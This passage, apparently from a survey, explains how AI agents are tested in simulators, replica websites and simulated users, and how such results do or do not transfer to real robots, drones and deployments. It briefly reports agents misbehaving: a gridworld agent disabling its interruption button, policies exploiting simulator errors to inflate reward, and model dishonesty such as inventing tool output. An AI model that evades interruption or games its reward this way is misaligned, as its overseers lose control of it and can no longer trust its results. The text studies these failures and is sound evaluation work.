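| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 |

The simulator is equally accurate in every row. The lemma still gives a useful guarantee with g = 0.99 but almost none with g = 0.999, where the total depends on roughly a thousand steps and the error could be as large as 999 on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

The lemma gives an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may be far smaller, but large errors are possible. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step in the simulator, but in the real world there is a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step that the bank will freeze the shop's account for good. With g = 0.999, the simulated total is 1,000 and the real one is about 500. If the bank always unfroze the account after five steps, the shop would lose only about 5. Most of the damage comes from being unable to recover, as with the copied mistakes in imitation learning.

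The lemma is hard to use in practice for two reasons. First, e has to hold everywhere the policy goes, but developers usually check a simulator on ordinary behaviour. Sims's simulator was accurate for ordinary swimming, but his creatures evolved to swim in the way it modelled least accurately. Second, total variation is a very strict measure for anything involving language. Real and simulated customers will almost never use exactly the same sentences, so e is close to 1 unless developers compare something coarser, such as what each customer is asking for. Developers can also compare a simulator's forecasts directly with what happened after release.

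### When part of the world is enough

A live trial also covers only part of what an agent will face after deployment. A trial on real refunds in March includes no Christmas returns, and nobody can test an agent on next year's customers. If incompleteness alone made a test inadequate, no test would be adequate. Anyone who says the mock shop is not good enough therefore has to argue that something it leaves out matters.

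What a simulator leaves out makes no difference if the policy relies only on features that the simulator reproduces. *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes a policy that would survive the moved bridge in the lava world because it senses where the lava is and steers around it, whereas a policy that had memorised the route would not survive. Both would get full marks on the original map, so developers have to find out which they have. They can change things that should not matter and check that the agent's behaviour stays the same.

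An omission may also be harmless, as when the mock shop leaves out the colour of the customer's curtains. Careful developers can make some larger omissions harmless too. If the bank itself blocks any refund above twenty pounds, the shop can't lose more than that on any one payment, even if the agent mishandles a claim for two thousand. Singh and colleagues allow that a separate safeguard like this can make it unnecessary to show that the agent perceives the world correctly, as long as the safeguard does not depend on the same perception. A limit that relied on the agent to report the size of each refund would fail this condition. The safeguard must also be tested.

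An omission that is harmless with one agent may be dangerous with another. Leaving the staff chat out of the mock shop hardly matters for an agent that can only fill in forms, but a more capable agent, once deployed, might find the real chat and persuade an employee to approve a payment.

A partial test environment can be enough if the agent recognises unfamiliar cases and stops. The refund agent can hand an odd claim to staff, which takes a little time, but a car in fast traffic can't always stop safely. Recognising unfamiliar cases is also difficult, as Amodei and colleagues showed with their speech recogniser, which was often confident when it was wrong. Developers can test for this by keeping gift returns out of training and checking whether the agent asks for help when one arrives, but the result is weaker evidence about cases nobody has thought of.

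### Failing and passing a simple test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* uses environments no larger than ten cells by ten, which leave out nearly all of the real world. The paper argues that they are still useful because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such simple conditions is unlikely to behave safely in complicated ones. Safe behavior in the simple conditions does not imply safe behavior in complicated ones, and the paper warns that a set of tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

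Suppose half of all candidate agents are unsafe, and a crude test fails 30% of the unsafe ones and 2% of the safe ones. An agent that fails the test has about a 94% chance of being unsafe. An agent that passes still has about a 42% chance, only a little below the initial 50%. These figures assume that the two failure rates are known exactly. In practice, developers also have to allow for the limited number of tests they can run.

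Failing this test is informative because safe agents seldom fail it. If 30% of safe agents and 30% of unsafe agents failed, developers couldn't use the result to tell them apart. A buggy simulator can fail safe agents, for example by freezing halfway through a refund and recording the case as the agent's mistake, so developers need to look at how an agent failed before they draw conclusions about it.

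Whether an agent passes a test can also depend on small details of its software. In one gridworld, an agent walking to its goal has a 50% chance of an interruption that holds it in place until the episode ends. It can take a longer route and press a button that disables the interruption, but the designers do not want it to. Of the two algorithms tested, one learned to press the button. The other, Rainbow, showed no tendency to avoid interruption, as theory had predicted for algorithms of its type. But this depended on a small change the researchers had made to its software, so that when an interruption overrode Rainbow's move, the algorithm learned from the move that happened instead of the one it had chosen. Someone who installed a version without this change could not rely on the result.

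### From a test result to a claim about the world

Singh and colleagues offer a way to check whether a test result supports a claim about deployment. They identify six kinds of assumption that such a claim depends on.

| Assumption | What has to be true | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The test reproduces the features that the claim depends on | The mock payment service has realistic delays and faults |
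| Coverage | The testers have set out which events and attacks they tried | They list every type of fraud in the test |
| Observability | The testers know what their records cannot show | The logs include actual payments as well as the agent's messages |
| Containment | The possible harm during the test has a limit | The agent cannot reach the real bank |
| Transfer | There is a good reason to expect similar results in the world | Earlier results in the mock shop matched results with customers |
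| Governance | Somebody has a defined responsibility to review the evidence | A manager sees the failed tests before deciding on release |

They then grade the evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong on up to fifteen dimensions, which include timing, containment and transfer to the real world. Their rule that a claim is only as strong as its weakest necessary evidence then becomes

L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D)

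where D is the claim, L(D) is the highest grade it can have, Rel(D) is the set of dimensions without which the argument for it would collapse, and e(d) is the grade on each.

One of their worked examples resembles the refund agent. A language-model agent does well in WebArena, a set of websites that testers host themselves, and in ToolSandbox, where it uses software tools whose state changes as it works. The agent's developers want to claim that it can safely use real accounts. If they have kept complete records of a fixed set of tasks, they get strong grades for observability and reproducibility. Their grade for resistance to attacks is weak if they never hid hostile instructions in the material the agent reads, and their grade for transfer is weak if they left irreversible actions out of the tests. They have no evidence that the permission controls would limit what the agent can do in a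 real account, so the overall grade is "absent".

Even a thousand more successful tasks would not raise this grade. The developers would have to test the permission controls, perhaps on their own real accounts holding very little money, and then address the weak evidence. Until then, they can make the narrower claim that the agent completes certain tasks with the tools it had in the sandbox.

The rule helps reviewers find what is missing, but it doesn't estimate the probability that an agent is safe. A claim with one weak piece of evidence gets the same grade as a claim with five weak pieces. Even strong grades throughout would not prove the claim, because parts that work separately can fail together. The result also depends on which dimensions the reviewers consider necessary. The grades in the examples are the researchers' judgements about described set-ups, not measurements. By those judgements,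 none of the sandbox types they compared had strong evidence of transfer to the real world when graded against a claim about deployment.

### What a controlled test adds to a live one

Sandboxes fall short of reality, but *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that they are still useful alongside live tests because the two provide complementary evidence. When an agent searches the live web, it may give a wrong answer because its model reasoned badly or because a page had disappeared. The final score doesn't show which happened. BrowseComp, a test of web research, has this problem because its results depend on the search service and the state of the web at the time. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of checked documents, which makes it easier to compare models but leaves out changes on the web.

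Zhu and colleagues compare controlled testing with a wind tunnel. Engineers can compare two wings in a tunnel because both face the same airflow, but their measurements do not guarantee how either wing will perform in untested conditions. They suggest testing the same agent on the live web, on a saved copy and on copies from several dates to see whether its performance changes. Their argument is mainly about comparing how well language-model agents perform, and they say applying it to safety tests needs further study.

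The case for using both seems to carry over to the refund agent. Suppose it pays the same customer twice during a live trial. The staff now know that this can happen, but the payment service, the customer's wording or the agent's reasoning could have caused it. In the mock shop they can repeat the case a hundred times, changing one of these each time. If the second payment appears only when the payment service is slow to respond, they have probably found the cause, and they can add slow responses to every later test.

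## Carrying skills from simulation to physical machines

Robotics and driving have the longest record of preparing agents in simulation. The results are also easy to see in physical machines, since a robot hand either drops a cube or holds it.

In a survey of the field, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, use "reality gap" for the difference between a simulated environment and the real one. The performance gap, which many engineers call the sim-to-real gap, is the difference between one policy's results in the two:

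performance gap = |J(simulator) − J(world)|

where J is the total reward the policy can expect. The survey holds that nobody can remove the reality gap completely, but that nobody has to, because a policy can do well in both places if it tolerates the differences. (A policy that fails everywhere also has a performance gap of zero, so engineers want a high score as well as a small gap.) They can make the simulator more accurate or make the policy less sensitive to its errors, and most successful projects have done some of each.

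### Fitting the simulator to the machine

Researchers at OpenAI trained a humanoid robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how they first adjusted their simulator to match the hand. They sent the same series of commands to the real hand and the simulated one, with both moving freely, and recorded the joint positions. The two hands moved visibly differently. The outer two joints of each simulated finger always travelled about the same distance, whereas in the real fingers, as in human ones, the joint nearer the palm bends first.

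The researchers added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger except the thumb, to reproduce this bending. They then searched for the parameter values θ that minimised

error(θ) = √(average over time of (real position − simulated position)²)

The method takes recorded commands and movements and produces a simulator that reproduces those movements. In this case, policies trained in the new simulator did significantly better.

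A simulator fitted to a real machine matches it only in the behaviour the engineers recorded. Recordings of a robot hand moving freely, for example, reveal little about how its fingers will grip a cube. The fit can also go out of date, because parts wear and temperatures change. Akkaya and colleagues reran an older policy that turned a block to one target position after another. It had once averaged 18.8 targets in a row on the real hand, but this time it averaged 4.0. They presumed that changes to their set-up had caused the drop.

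### Training across many simulators

A Rubik's cube has 26 outer pieces that rub, flex and jam, and Akkaya and colleagues thought they could not capture it accurately. They matched the simulated cube only roughly to a real one and relied on domain randomisation, which means training one policy across many varied simulators. It works as follows:

1. The engineers list what might differ between simulator and world, such as friction, size, delays and lighting, and choose a range for each.
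2. At the start of each practice run, a program draws a value from every range and sets up a simulator with those values.
3. The policy practises there without being told the values, and the training algorithm adjusts it.
4. After a great many runs, the engineers put the policy on the real machine.

The training algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average reward across all the variants of the simulation. A policy that copes with every variant may also cope with the real world, if the real world is close enough to one of them.

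If the ranges are narrow, they may leave out the real values, but Akkaya and colleagues found that a new policy took longer to learn when fixed ranges were wider. They therefore automated the choice. Training began in a single simulator with the measured values. From time to time, the program set one parameter to the edge of its range and tested the policy there. The range grew by a step if the average score was high enough and shrank if it was too low. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. The researchers did not expect such variation in the laboratory, but wanted enough variety to stop the policy from memorising a separate solution for each simulator.

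The network that judged the cube's position from camera images was also trained with randomisation, and without real photographs. A version trained without randomisation misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in the real world. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in the real world.

The results for the block were less consistent. A trial ended when the hand had reached 50 targets, dropped the block or run out of time.

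| How the ranges were chosen | Average targets reached in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Choosing between the first two policies by their simulated scores would have meant choosing the one that performed worse in the real world. The first policy had an advantage in simulation because the test simulators used the same hand-chosen ranges as its training. The real-world averages come from only ten trials each, but the difference is large.

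Domain randomisation can vary only what somebody has put into the simulator. Varying friction, for example, does not prepare an agent for slack in a motor unless someone models that slack too. Akkaya and colleagues modelled several such effects, and they also used randomly generated neural networks to disturb the simulation, to stand in for effects they had missed.

### Adapting to the real machine during use

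The hand's policy also had a memory that took in its recent observations. The policy could use what these revealed about the cube it was holding to adjust its later actions, even though training had finished and the network's weights no longer changed.

Akkaya and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube repeatedly. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones took about 4. When the researchers wiped the memory partway through, the policy slowed down and then recovered. When they disabled a joint, the policy failed more often at first and then less often as it adjusted. A separate small network could usually predict from the memory's contents whether the cube was larger or smaller than average.

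The weakness of this method is that the policy has to act before it has adapted to the physical system it controls. In simulation it failed most often in the first few flips, and the real hand also seemed more likely to drop the cube early on. A dropped cube does no harm, but a car that needs its first few bends to adapt to how its brakes respond could hurt someone.

For the final test, ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy only had to carry out the moves. The test sequence needed 26 quarter-turns, as many as the hardest scrambles require, and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed all 43 moves in two of its ten trials and at least 22 of them in six. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When cameras supplied the angles instead, the policy completed half the sequence in two of ten trials and the full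 sequence in none.

The policy had practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, all in simulation. Its performance shows that a delicate skill can transfer without any practice on the real machine, though not that it transfers reliably, since the hand failed in eight of the ten hardest trials. Real data also contributed, through the measurements used to fit the simulator.

### Correcting the simulator with a little real data

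Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, took a different approach with Swift, a drone that races through a course of square gates. They did not randomise the physics at all. They measured where their simulator was wrong and corrected it:

1. They trained a policy in simulation for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.
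2. They flew the policy around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds altogether, while a motion-capture system tracked the drone's exact position.
3. They compared the drone's own estimates of its position with the exact ones and built a statistical model of the errors. They did the same for the difference between its predicted and actual acceleration.
4. They added both error models to the simulator and trained the policy there for another 20 million steps.
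5. They flew the new policy with only the sensors on board.

A second round of corrections made almost no difference.

Swift then raced three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race time beat the best human time by half a second.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested how much the corrections mattered by running several methods in a more realistic simulator, with accurate aerodynamics, realistic sensor errors or both. A conventional planning system, a policy trained only in the idealised simulator and a policy trained with domain randomisation all failed to finish a lap. Swift's method succeeded every time. The researchers concede that the comparison was not entirely fair, since only Swift had the real data. When they gave the other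 methods the same model of sensor errors, all improved, but only Swift reliably completed the track.

Swift's simulator relied on more real flight data than the 50 seconds used for its last correction. Its aerodynamics and battery model already came from measurements of real flights, some on the same track. The 50 seconds also described one drone on one course, flown by a policy much like the one that would race. Kaufmann and colleagues say the errors depend on all three, and that Swift can fail if the lighting changes.

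Swift's policy received no information about the other drone. Four of its ten defeats came from collisions with the opponent, which more accurate aerodynamics in the simulator would not have prevented.

### Contact, soft objects and people

Walking and flying skills have transferred well from simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues credit fast parallel simulation for the success of four-legged robots that cross difficult ground and of the racing drones. Skills that involve touching objects are harder to transfer, though some robots trained in simulation have assembled parts.

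When a gripper closes on an object, the surfaces deform, friction changes with speed, and the contact can suddenly switch from sticking to slipping. Simulators usually use a simpler model, such as forces at a few points, because the full calculation would be too slow. As a result, a grasp that holds in simulation may slip in the real world. Most robot simulators also treat objects as perfectly rigid, so they model soft objects such as shirts poorly.

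People are hard to simulate. Engineers usually represent them as simple agents with set movements and basic reactions, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to exploit this simplified behavior. For example, a delivery robot might learn to drive straight at pedestrians because the simulated ones always step aside.

### Practice on real robots

For tasks like folding laundry, some engineers let the robot practise in the world. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how they did this at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and puts out movements. It had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. For each new task they added demonstrations of that task and then repeated these steps:

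1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict, from any moment in an attempt, how long the robot still needs to succeed.
3. The developers use these predictions to work out whether each action made success more or less likely than expected, and label the action accordingly.
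4. They retrain the policy on the whole collection, including the bad actions and their labels. In use, they ask it for actions of the good kind.

The expert's corrections work much like those in DAgger, since they start from situations the robot's own mistakes led to. Amin and colleagues found them useful for large errors but not for finer points such as speed, which the robot improved through its own attempts.

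Practice more than doubled successful tasks per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy had often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no expert corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Cardboard box assembly improved more slowly, with output falling after the first round of 960 attempts and doubling only after the second.

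These tasks involve cloth, cardboard and liquids, which are hard to simulate. But Amin and colleagues did not train a policy in simulation for comparison, so their results don't show that the robot could only have learned the tasks through real practice. The practice also took a lot of human effort, because people had to judge the attempts and reset the scene. The robot could safely fail hundreds of times because a badly folded shirt doesn't hurt anyone.

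### World models learned from video

For materials that are hard to simulate, engineers can also use a world model as the simulator. They can train it on recordings without writing equations for cloth or friction.

A team at Google DeepMind turned Veo 2, a model that generates video, into a simulator for testing robots (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*). They first trained it further on recordings of robots at work. The model takes in the current view from four cameras and the robot's planned movements, and generates the next few images. The robot's policy uses those images to choose its next movements, which go back into the model. After eight seconds of this, a person watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

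The team could also edit the opening image to add a hazard. In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" The simulated robot touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers then set up similar scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. This is a good use for an imperfect simulator, because the researchers found the danger without risk to anyone and confirmed it with a simple physical check. But they report examples rather than a rate, so it is unclear how often the simulator predicts a false danger or misses a real one.

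The video model sometimes gets physical contact wrong, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Eight seconds is also short compared with the espresso and laundry tasks, which take minutes.

### Do simulated scores predict real ones?

Researchers can check a simulator by running the same policies in simulation and on a real robot. They often report Pearson's r, which is 1 when real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones. Another measure, the mean maximum rank violation, shows how badly the simulator misorders the policies:

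MMRV = average over policies i of the largest |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| among the policies j that the simulator puts on the wrong side of i

where R is a policy's real success rate. A simulator that never misorders two policies scores 0.

MMRV and r can both be perfect even when the simulated success rates are far from the real ones. Suppose three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on the real robot, and 45%, 40% and 35% of the time in simulation. The simulator halves every score but keeps the policies in the right order, so MMRV is 0 and r is 1. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests policies for a surgical robot in a learned simulator, therefore also uses the mean bias error, the average of the simulated score minus the real one. In this example, it is −40 percentage points.

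Recent simulators have been good at ranking policies. Choromanski and colleagues compared eight policies in over 1,600 real trials, and a video model ranked them accurately on familiar tasks. They also tested one policy with new backgrounds, distracting toys and unfamiliar objects. The model predicted which changes would hurt performance most, with r = 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. *RoboWorld* (2026) compared a learned simulator with RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-world results, and found r = 0.989 across eight policies. Agreement improved with more trials. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports r = 0.91 over three tasks.

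The scores themselves are less dependable. Choromanski and colleagues' simulated success rates were lower than the real ones. In *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs real scenes in simulation, most simulated rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low. But *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality, so developers cannot assume that a simulator underestimates real performance.

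Simulation no longer fails completely with soft objects. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tested policies that packed toys and routed ropes. Simulated scores generally rose and fell with the real ones during training, though for some policies the success rates differed. Each version of a policy had only 16 to 27 attempts, so part of that difference may be chance.

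The high correlations are limited evidence that a simulator can predict real performance. It is easy to distinguish a policy that usually fails from one that usually succeeds, and a few such pairs will raise r. Choromanski and colleagues found it harder to separate their policies on unfamiliar objects, where all of them did badly. Someone deciding whether to release a good policy may need to know whether it fails once in a hundred attempts or once in a thousand, and none of these correlations measures that. Test scenes that resemble the simulator's training data can also make it look more accurate than it would be in other scenes. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* drew its 20 starting positions for each task from the same distribution as that data. Matched scenes are also laborious to build, and *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared simulation with reality on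 only one task, with three policies.

How a policy was trained also matters. The Gemini policies learned from people's demonstrations on real robots, so they could not learn the video model's mistakes. The OpenAI hand's policies learned in simulation, and one of them scored 42.5 there but only 2.7 in the real world. A simulator that correctly ranks policies trained on real-world demonstrations might still be misleading about policies trained in simulation.

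### Actions nobody took

A world model learns from records of a situation s, an action a and the situation s′ that followed. Training makes its average error on those records as small as possible:

average over recorded (s, a, s′) of error(prediction from s and a, compared with s′)

If nobody ever took action a in situation s, the model's prediction for that pair has no effect on its training score. In practice, the model extends what it has learned from similar cases, which may or may not work.

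Suppose that in every recording of a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, the driver slowed down and the pedestrian crossed safely. A world model trained on these recordings might learn that pedestrians cross safely whatever the car does, because it has no examples of a driver who kept going. A driving policy that practised in this model could then learn that slowing down only wastes time. A hand-written simulator has an advantage here because its equations for a moving car still apply when the driver doesn't slow down, but they don't predict how the pedestrian will react.

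Training simulators on more varied recordings can help. In February 2026 Waymo (2026), the driverless-car company, announced a world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Waymo points out that a simulator trained only on a company's own driving data learns from limited experience, whereas Genie 3 was trained on a large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can use the new model to simulate encounters with a tornado or an elephant. They can also replay a real drive with the car going ahead instead of giving way. According to Waymo, simulators that only reconstruct a recorded scene produce distorted images when the car strays too far from the original route, while the new model's images stay realistic.

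A simulated scene may look realistic and still show the wrong outcome. Videos can teach a model what an elephant looks like and how it walks, but probably very few show an elephant meeting a driverless taxi. Waymo's announcement contains no measurements of how well the model's predictions match real events. The company could check the model's predictions about ordinary traffic against the nearly 200 million miles its cars have driven without a human driver, but that would not establish whether its predictions about a tornado are accurate.

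Training a policy inside a world model makes these errors more serious. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a policy may exploit a world model's mistakes to inflate its estimated reward, much as Karl Sims's virtual creatures exploited his simulator. The survey concludes that world models are useful for comparing candidate actions and predicting risks but cannot replace measurements of physical outcomes.

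Engineers can reduce the problem by letting the new policy act in the world, recording what happens and retraining the world model. Kaufmann and colleagues corrected Swift's simulator in a similar way. But this requires trying the untested action for real, which takes a few minutes with a shirt. Nobody can deliberately record how a child reacts when a car fails to slow down, so designers of driving simulators have to rely on accident records, staged tests and their own assumptions about people for that case.

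## Simulating users, tools and traffic for language-model agents

Developers of software agents avoid much of what makes robots hard to simulate. They don't have to model cloth or friction, and a copy of a web shop can run much the same code as the original. But they do have to model people and the records people keep. The copy needs simulated customers, tools such as a fake payment service, and stored records that reflect what the agent has already done. It should also include other people's actions, because in a real shop a colleague may close a case while the agent is still working on it.

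Developers can build a working replica of a website, use a language model to play the customer or to make up the tools' responses, or replay real conversations with a new model. Many projects combine these methods.

### Replica websites and applications

Training an agent on live websites works badly. Tasks go out of date, some sites restrict bots, and many tasks need a login, which is dangerous to give a half-trained agent (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Fara-1.5*). *Weblica* (2026) adds that timeouts and bot detection have made such training unstable.

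Awadallah and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, kept live sites for tasks without logins or lasting effects. For the rest they built six replicas, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace, in these steps:

1. People carry out tasks in the kind of application the developers want to copy, and the developers record what they do.
2. A coding agent uses the recordings to write a copy with its own pages, server and database.
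3. A script fills the database with the records of an invented person, such as an employee at a small IT firm with an inbox, meetings and regular colleagues.
4. People try the copy and report faults, such as buttons that do nothing, and the coding agent fixes them. This usually takes three to five rounds.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, then attempted tasks in the replicas and on live sites, and the researchers trained smaller models to imitate the attempts that passed their checks. In a replica, GPT-5.4 could send an email or make a booking without affecting anyone, and a program reset the database between attempts. The researchers could also compare the database before and after each attempt, which in the mock shop would reveal a second refund even if the agent's messages mentioned only one.

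A simulated user answered the agent's questions. On a live site, if the agent asked whether to complete a purchase and the simulated user agreed, a real company would receive the order. For live sites, a separate language model therefore read each question first and stopped the attempt if the question concerned a purchase, a login, a message to a real person or something similar.

The nine-billion-parameter model from this project completed 63.4% of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks on 136 popular live websites. Its predecessor completed about 34%. The researchers had also improved the model that supplied and checked the examples, so the higher score doesn't show how much the replicas contributed.

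A replica built from recordings may behave correctly only for the actions that were recorded. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a coding agent recreates websites from screenshots, and according to the paper the copies are not identical to the originals. Real websites also change. *TimeWarp* (2026) simulates this by building several versions of the same site and testing whether an agent can handle all of them. Changes during a task have to be simulated separately. For example, a replica's calendar will not change while the agent is working unless someone programs a simulated colleague to move a meeting.

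### Invented documents and tool results

Building replicas is slow, so some researchers have a language model invent the environment's responses. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a description of each tool, the rules of the business, one example of a completed task and the conversation so far. In the paper's illustration, an airline's agent requests a customer's details. The simulator has no record of the customer, so it makes up a New York address, a date of birth and a credit card.

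Training on invented records like this one raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average score on τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, from 23.8% to 49.3%. Further practice with a simulator that responded to each action raised the score to 51.0%. However, τ²-bench also simulates its customers, using another language model to write their messages. The result shows that skills can carry over from one simulation to another, which is weaker evidence than success with real customers would be.

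In that further practice, the simulator also decided whether the agent had succeeded. If it wrongly treated a refund as allowed under the shop's rules, it could both invent a successful payment and reward the agent for making it. *EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that agents trained in hallucinated environments learn from corrupted rewards, and says that nobody had systematically measured how faithful such simulators are.

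Agents seem to perform better when their simulated training environments have been verified. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), agents trained in verified synthetic websites beat agents trained in unverified ones by 6.2 percentage points on tasks compatible with WebArena, 14.2 on WebShop and 16.5 on MiniWoB++. The full method also used more detailed rewards, so verification may not explain the whole gain. All three tests use artificial websites.

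Web search is a better test of transfer, because researchers can let a trained agent use a real search engine with little risk. In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a world of about 3,600 invented documents on fictional people and organisations. They kept a link between two documents only if at least 5 of 15 trial searches found the document it led to, so that every question had a findable answer. Because the facts were fictional, the agents had to search rather than answer from memory.

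Zhang and colleagues then tested the agents on questions about the real world. Seven of the tests used a saved copy of Wikipedia, and two harder ones used live web search. In their best-known comparison, a seven-billion-parameter model beat a model of the same size trained with live web search by an average of 10.6% in relative terms. On the seven Wikipedia tests, it averaged 58.6%, against 54.6% for the web-trained model. But the same method scored only 46.5% when it started from a version of the model already tuned to follow instructions, so it did not guarantee good transfer.

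They also had a financial reason to avoid the live web. One pass through 30,000 questions, with eight attempts at each and three searches per attempt, takes 720,000 searches and costs more than $500.

Other projects replaced the search engine. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a language model wrote the search results. Agents trained with a specially tuned seven-billion-parameter simulator did about as well as agents trained with Google Search, and agents trained with a larger simulator did better. Simulators that were only instructed to imitate a search engine gave worse results. *SSRL* (2025) had the agent write its own search results in training and then gave it real ones. It generally outperformed two earlier methods while using fewer live searches.

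Search may be unusually easy to learn in simulation, because the agent can practise phrasing queries and judging documents on invented text. Operating a phone seems harder. In *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (2025), training solely on simulated screens raised a model's success rate on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks, from 0% to 9%.

### Language models as customers

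Customers, unlike search engines, get annoyed when an agent asks them the same thing twice. Many tests of agents nevertheless use a language model as the customer, and *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reported that direct comparisons between simulated and real users were scarce.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made such a comparison with τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In each of its 165 tasks, a customer has a goal, such as booking a flight or returning an order. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers and had 31 language models play the same parts. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

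The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. Zhou and colleagues call the simulated version an "easy mode". A simulated customer tends to give a name, email address, order number and date in the opening message, whereas a person may just ask for help with a return. People also get angry when the agent makes mistakes, while simulated customers politely try another approach. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people.

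For each such feature, the researchers scored the resemblance as

resemblance = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the rate among people. GPT-4o's politeness scores about 48 out of 100. They averaged these scores within four kinds of behaviour, then combined them with two further measures, which compared the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall. When the researchers compared separate groups of people with one another in the same way, the score was 92.7.

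Making the simulators more realistic proved difficult. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people or users scored lower than the best general-purpose models. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a trial on 50 tasks.

Simulated customers do not always make an agent look better than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer.

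| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with people in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
| Fourth level | 60% | 39.0% |
| Average of all six levels | 50% | 45.2% |

The averages are fairly close because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Some of the gap at the hardest level may also be chance, since the agent can fail a task five times in a row through bad luck and then do better with real people. Such luck can't explain why the agent's success differed between groups. It completed 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated customers predicted results less accurately for the second group. A shop that tested its agent only with simulated customers might not discover that it served some real customers worse than others.

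An agent's measured success rate can depend on which language model simulates the customer. Seshadri and colleagues tested the same agent with different simulators, and its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%.

Both studies are limited because the participants were playing parts with no money at stake, and they dealt only with airline or shop agents. The automatic scoring is also debatable. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench counted as failures. Some of these disagreements may come from faults in the scoring, but a customer can also be happy with a refund that the shop's rules forbid.

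Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulated customers for quick, broad comparisons. They suggest that developers then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order. Agreement among several simulators cannot replace this check, just as it could not in the smart-home trials.

### Replaying real conversations

Real users have already written a great many messages to earlier models, with all the impatience and missing details that simulated customers lack. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method called deployment simulation, which replays such messages with a new model to forecast its behaviour after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, divide it into five steps:

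1. They take a random sample of users' messages from conversations with the previous model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix a grading procedure for each kind, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
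5. After release, they apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of ChatGPT's GPT-5 series, dated from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

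They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The others were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. Another language model graded the responses.

### How good were the forecasts?

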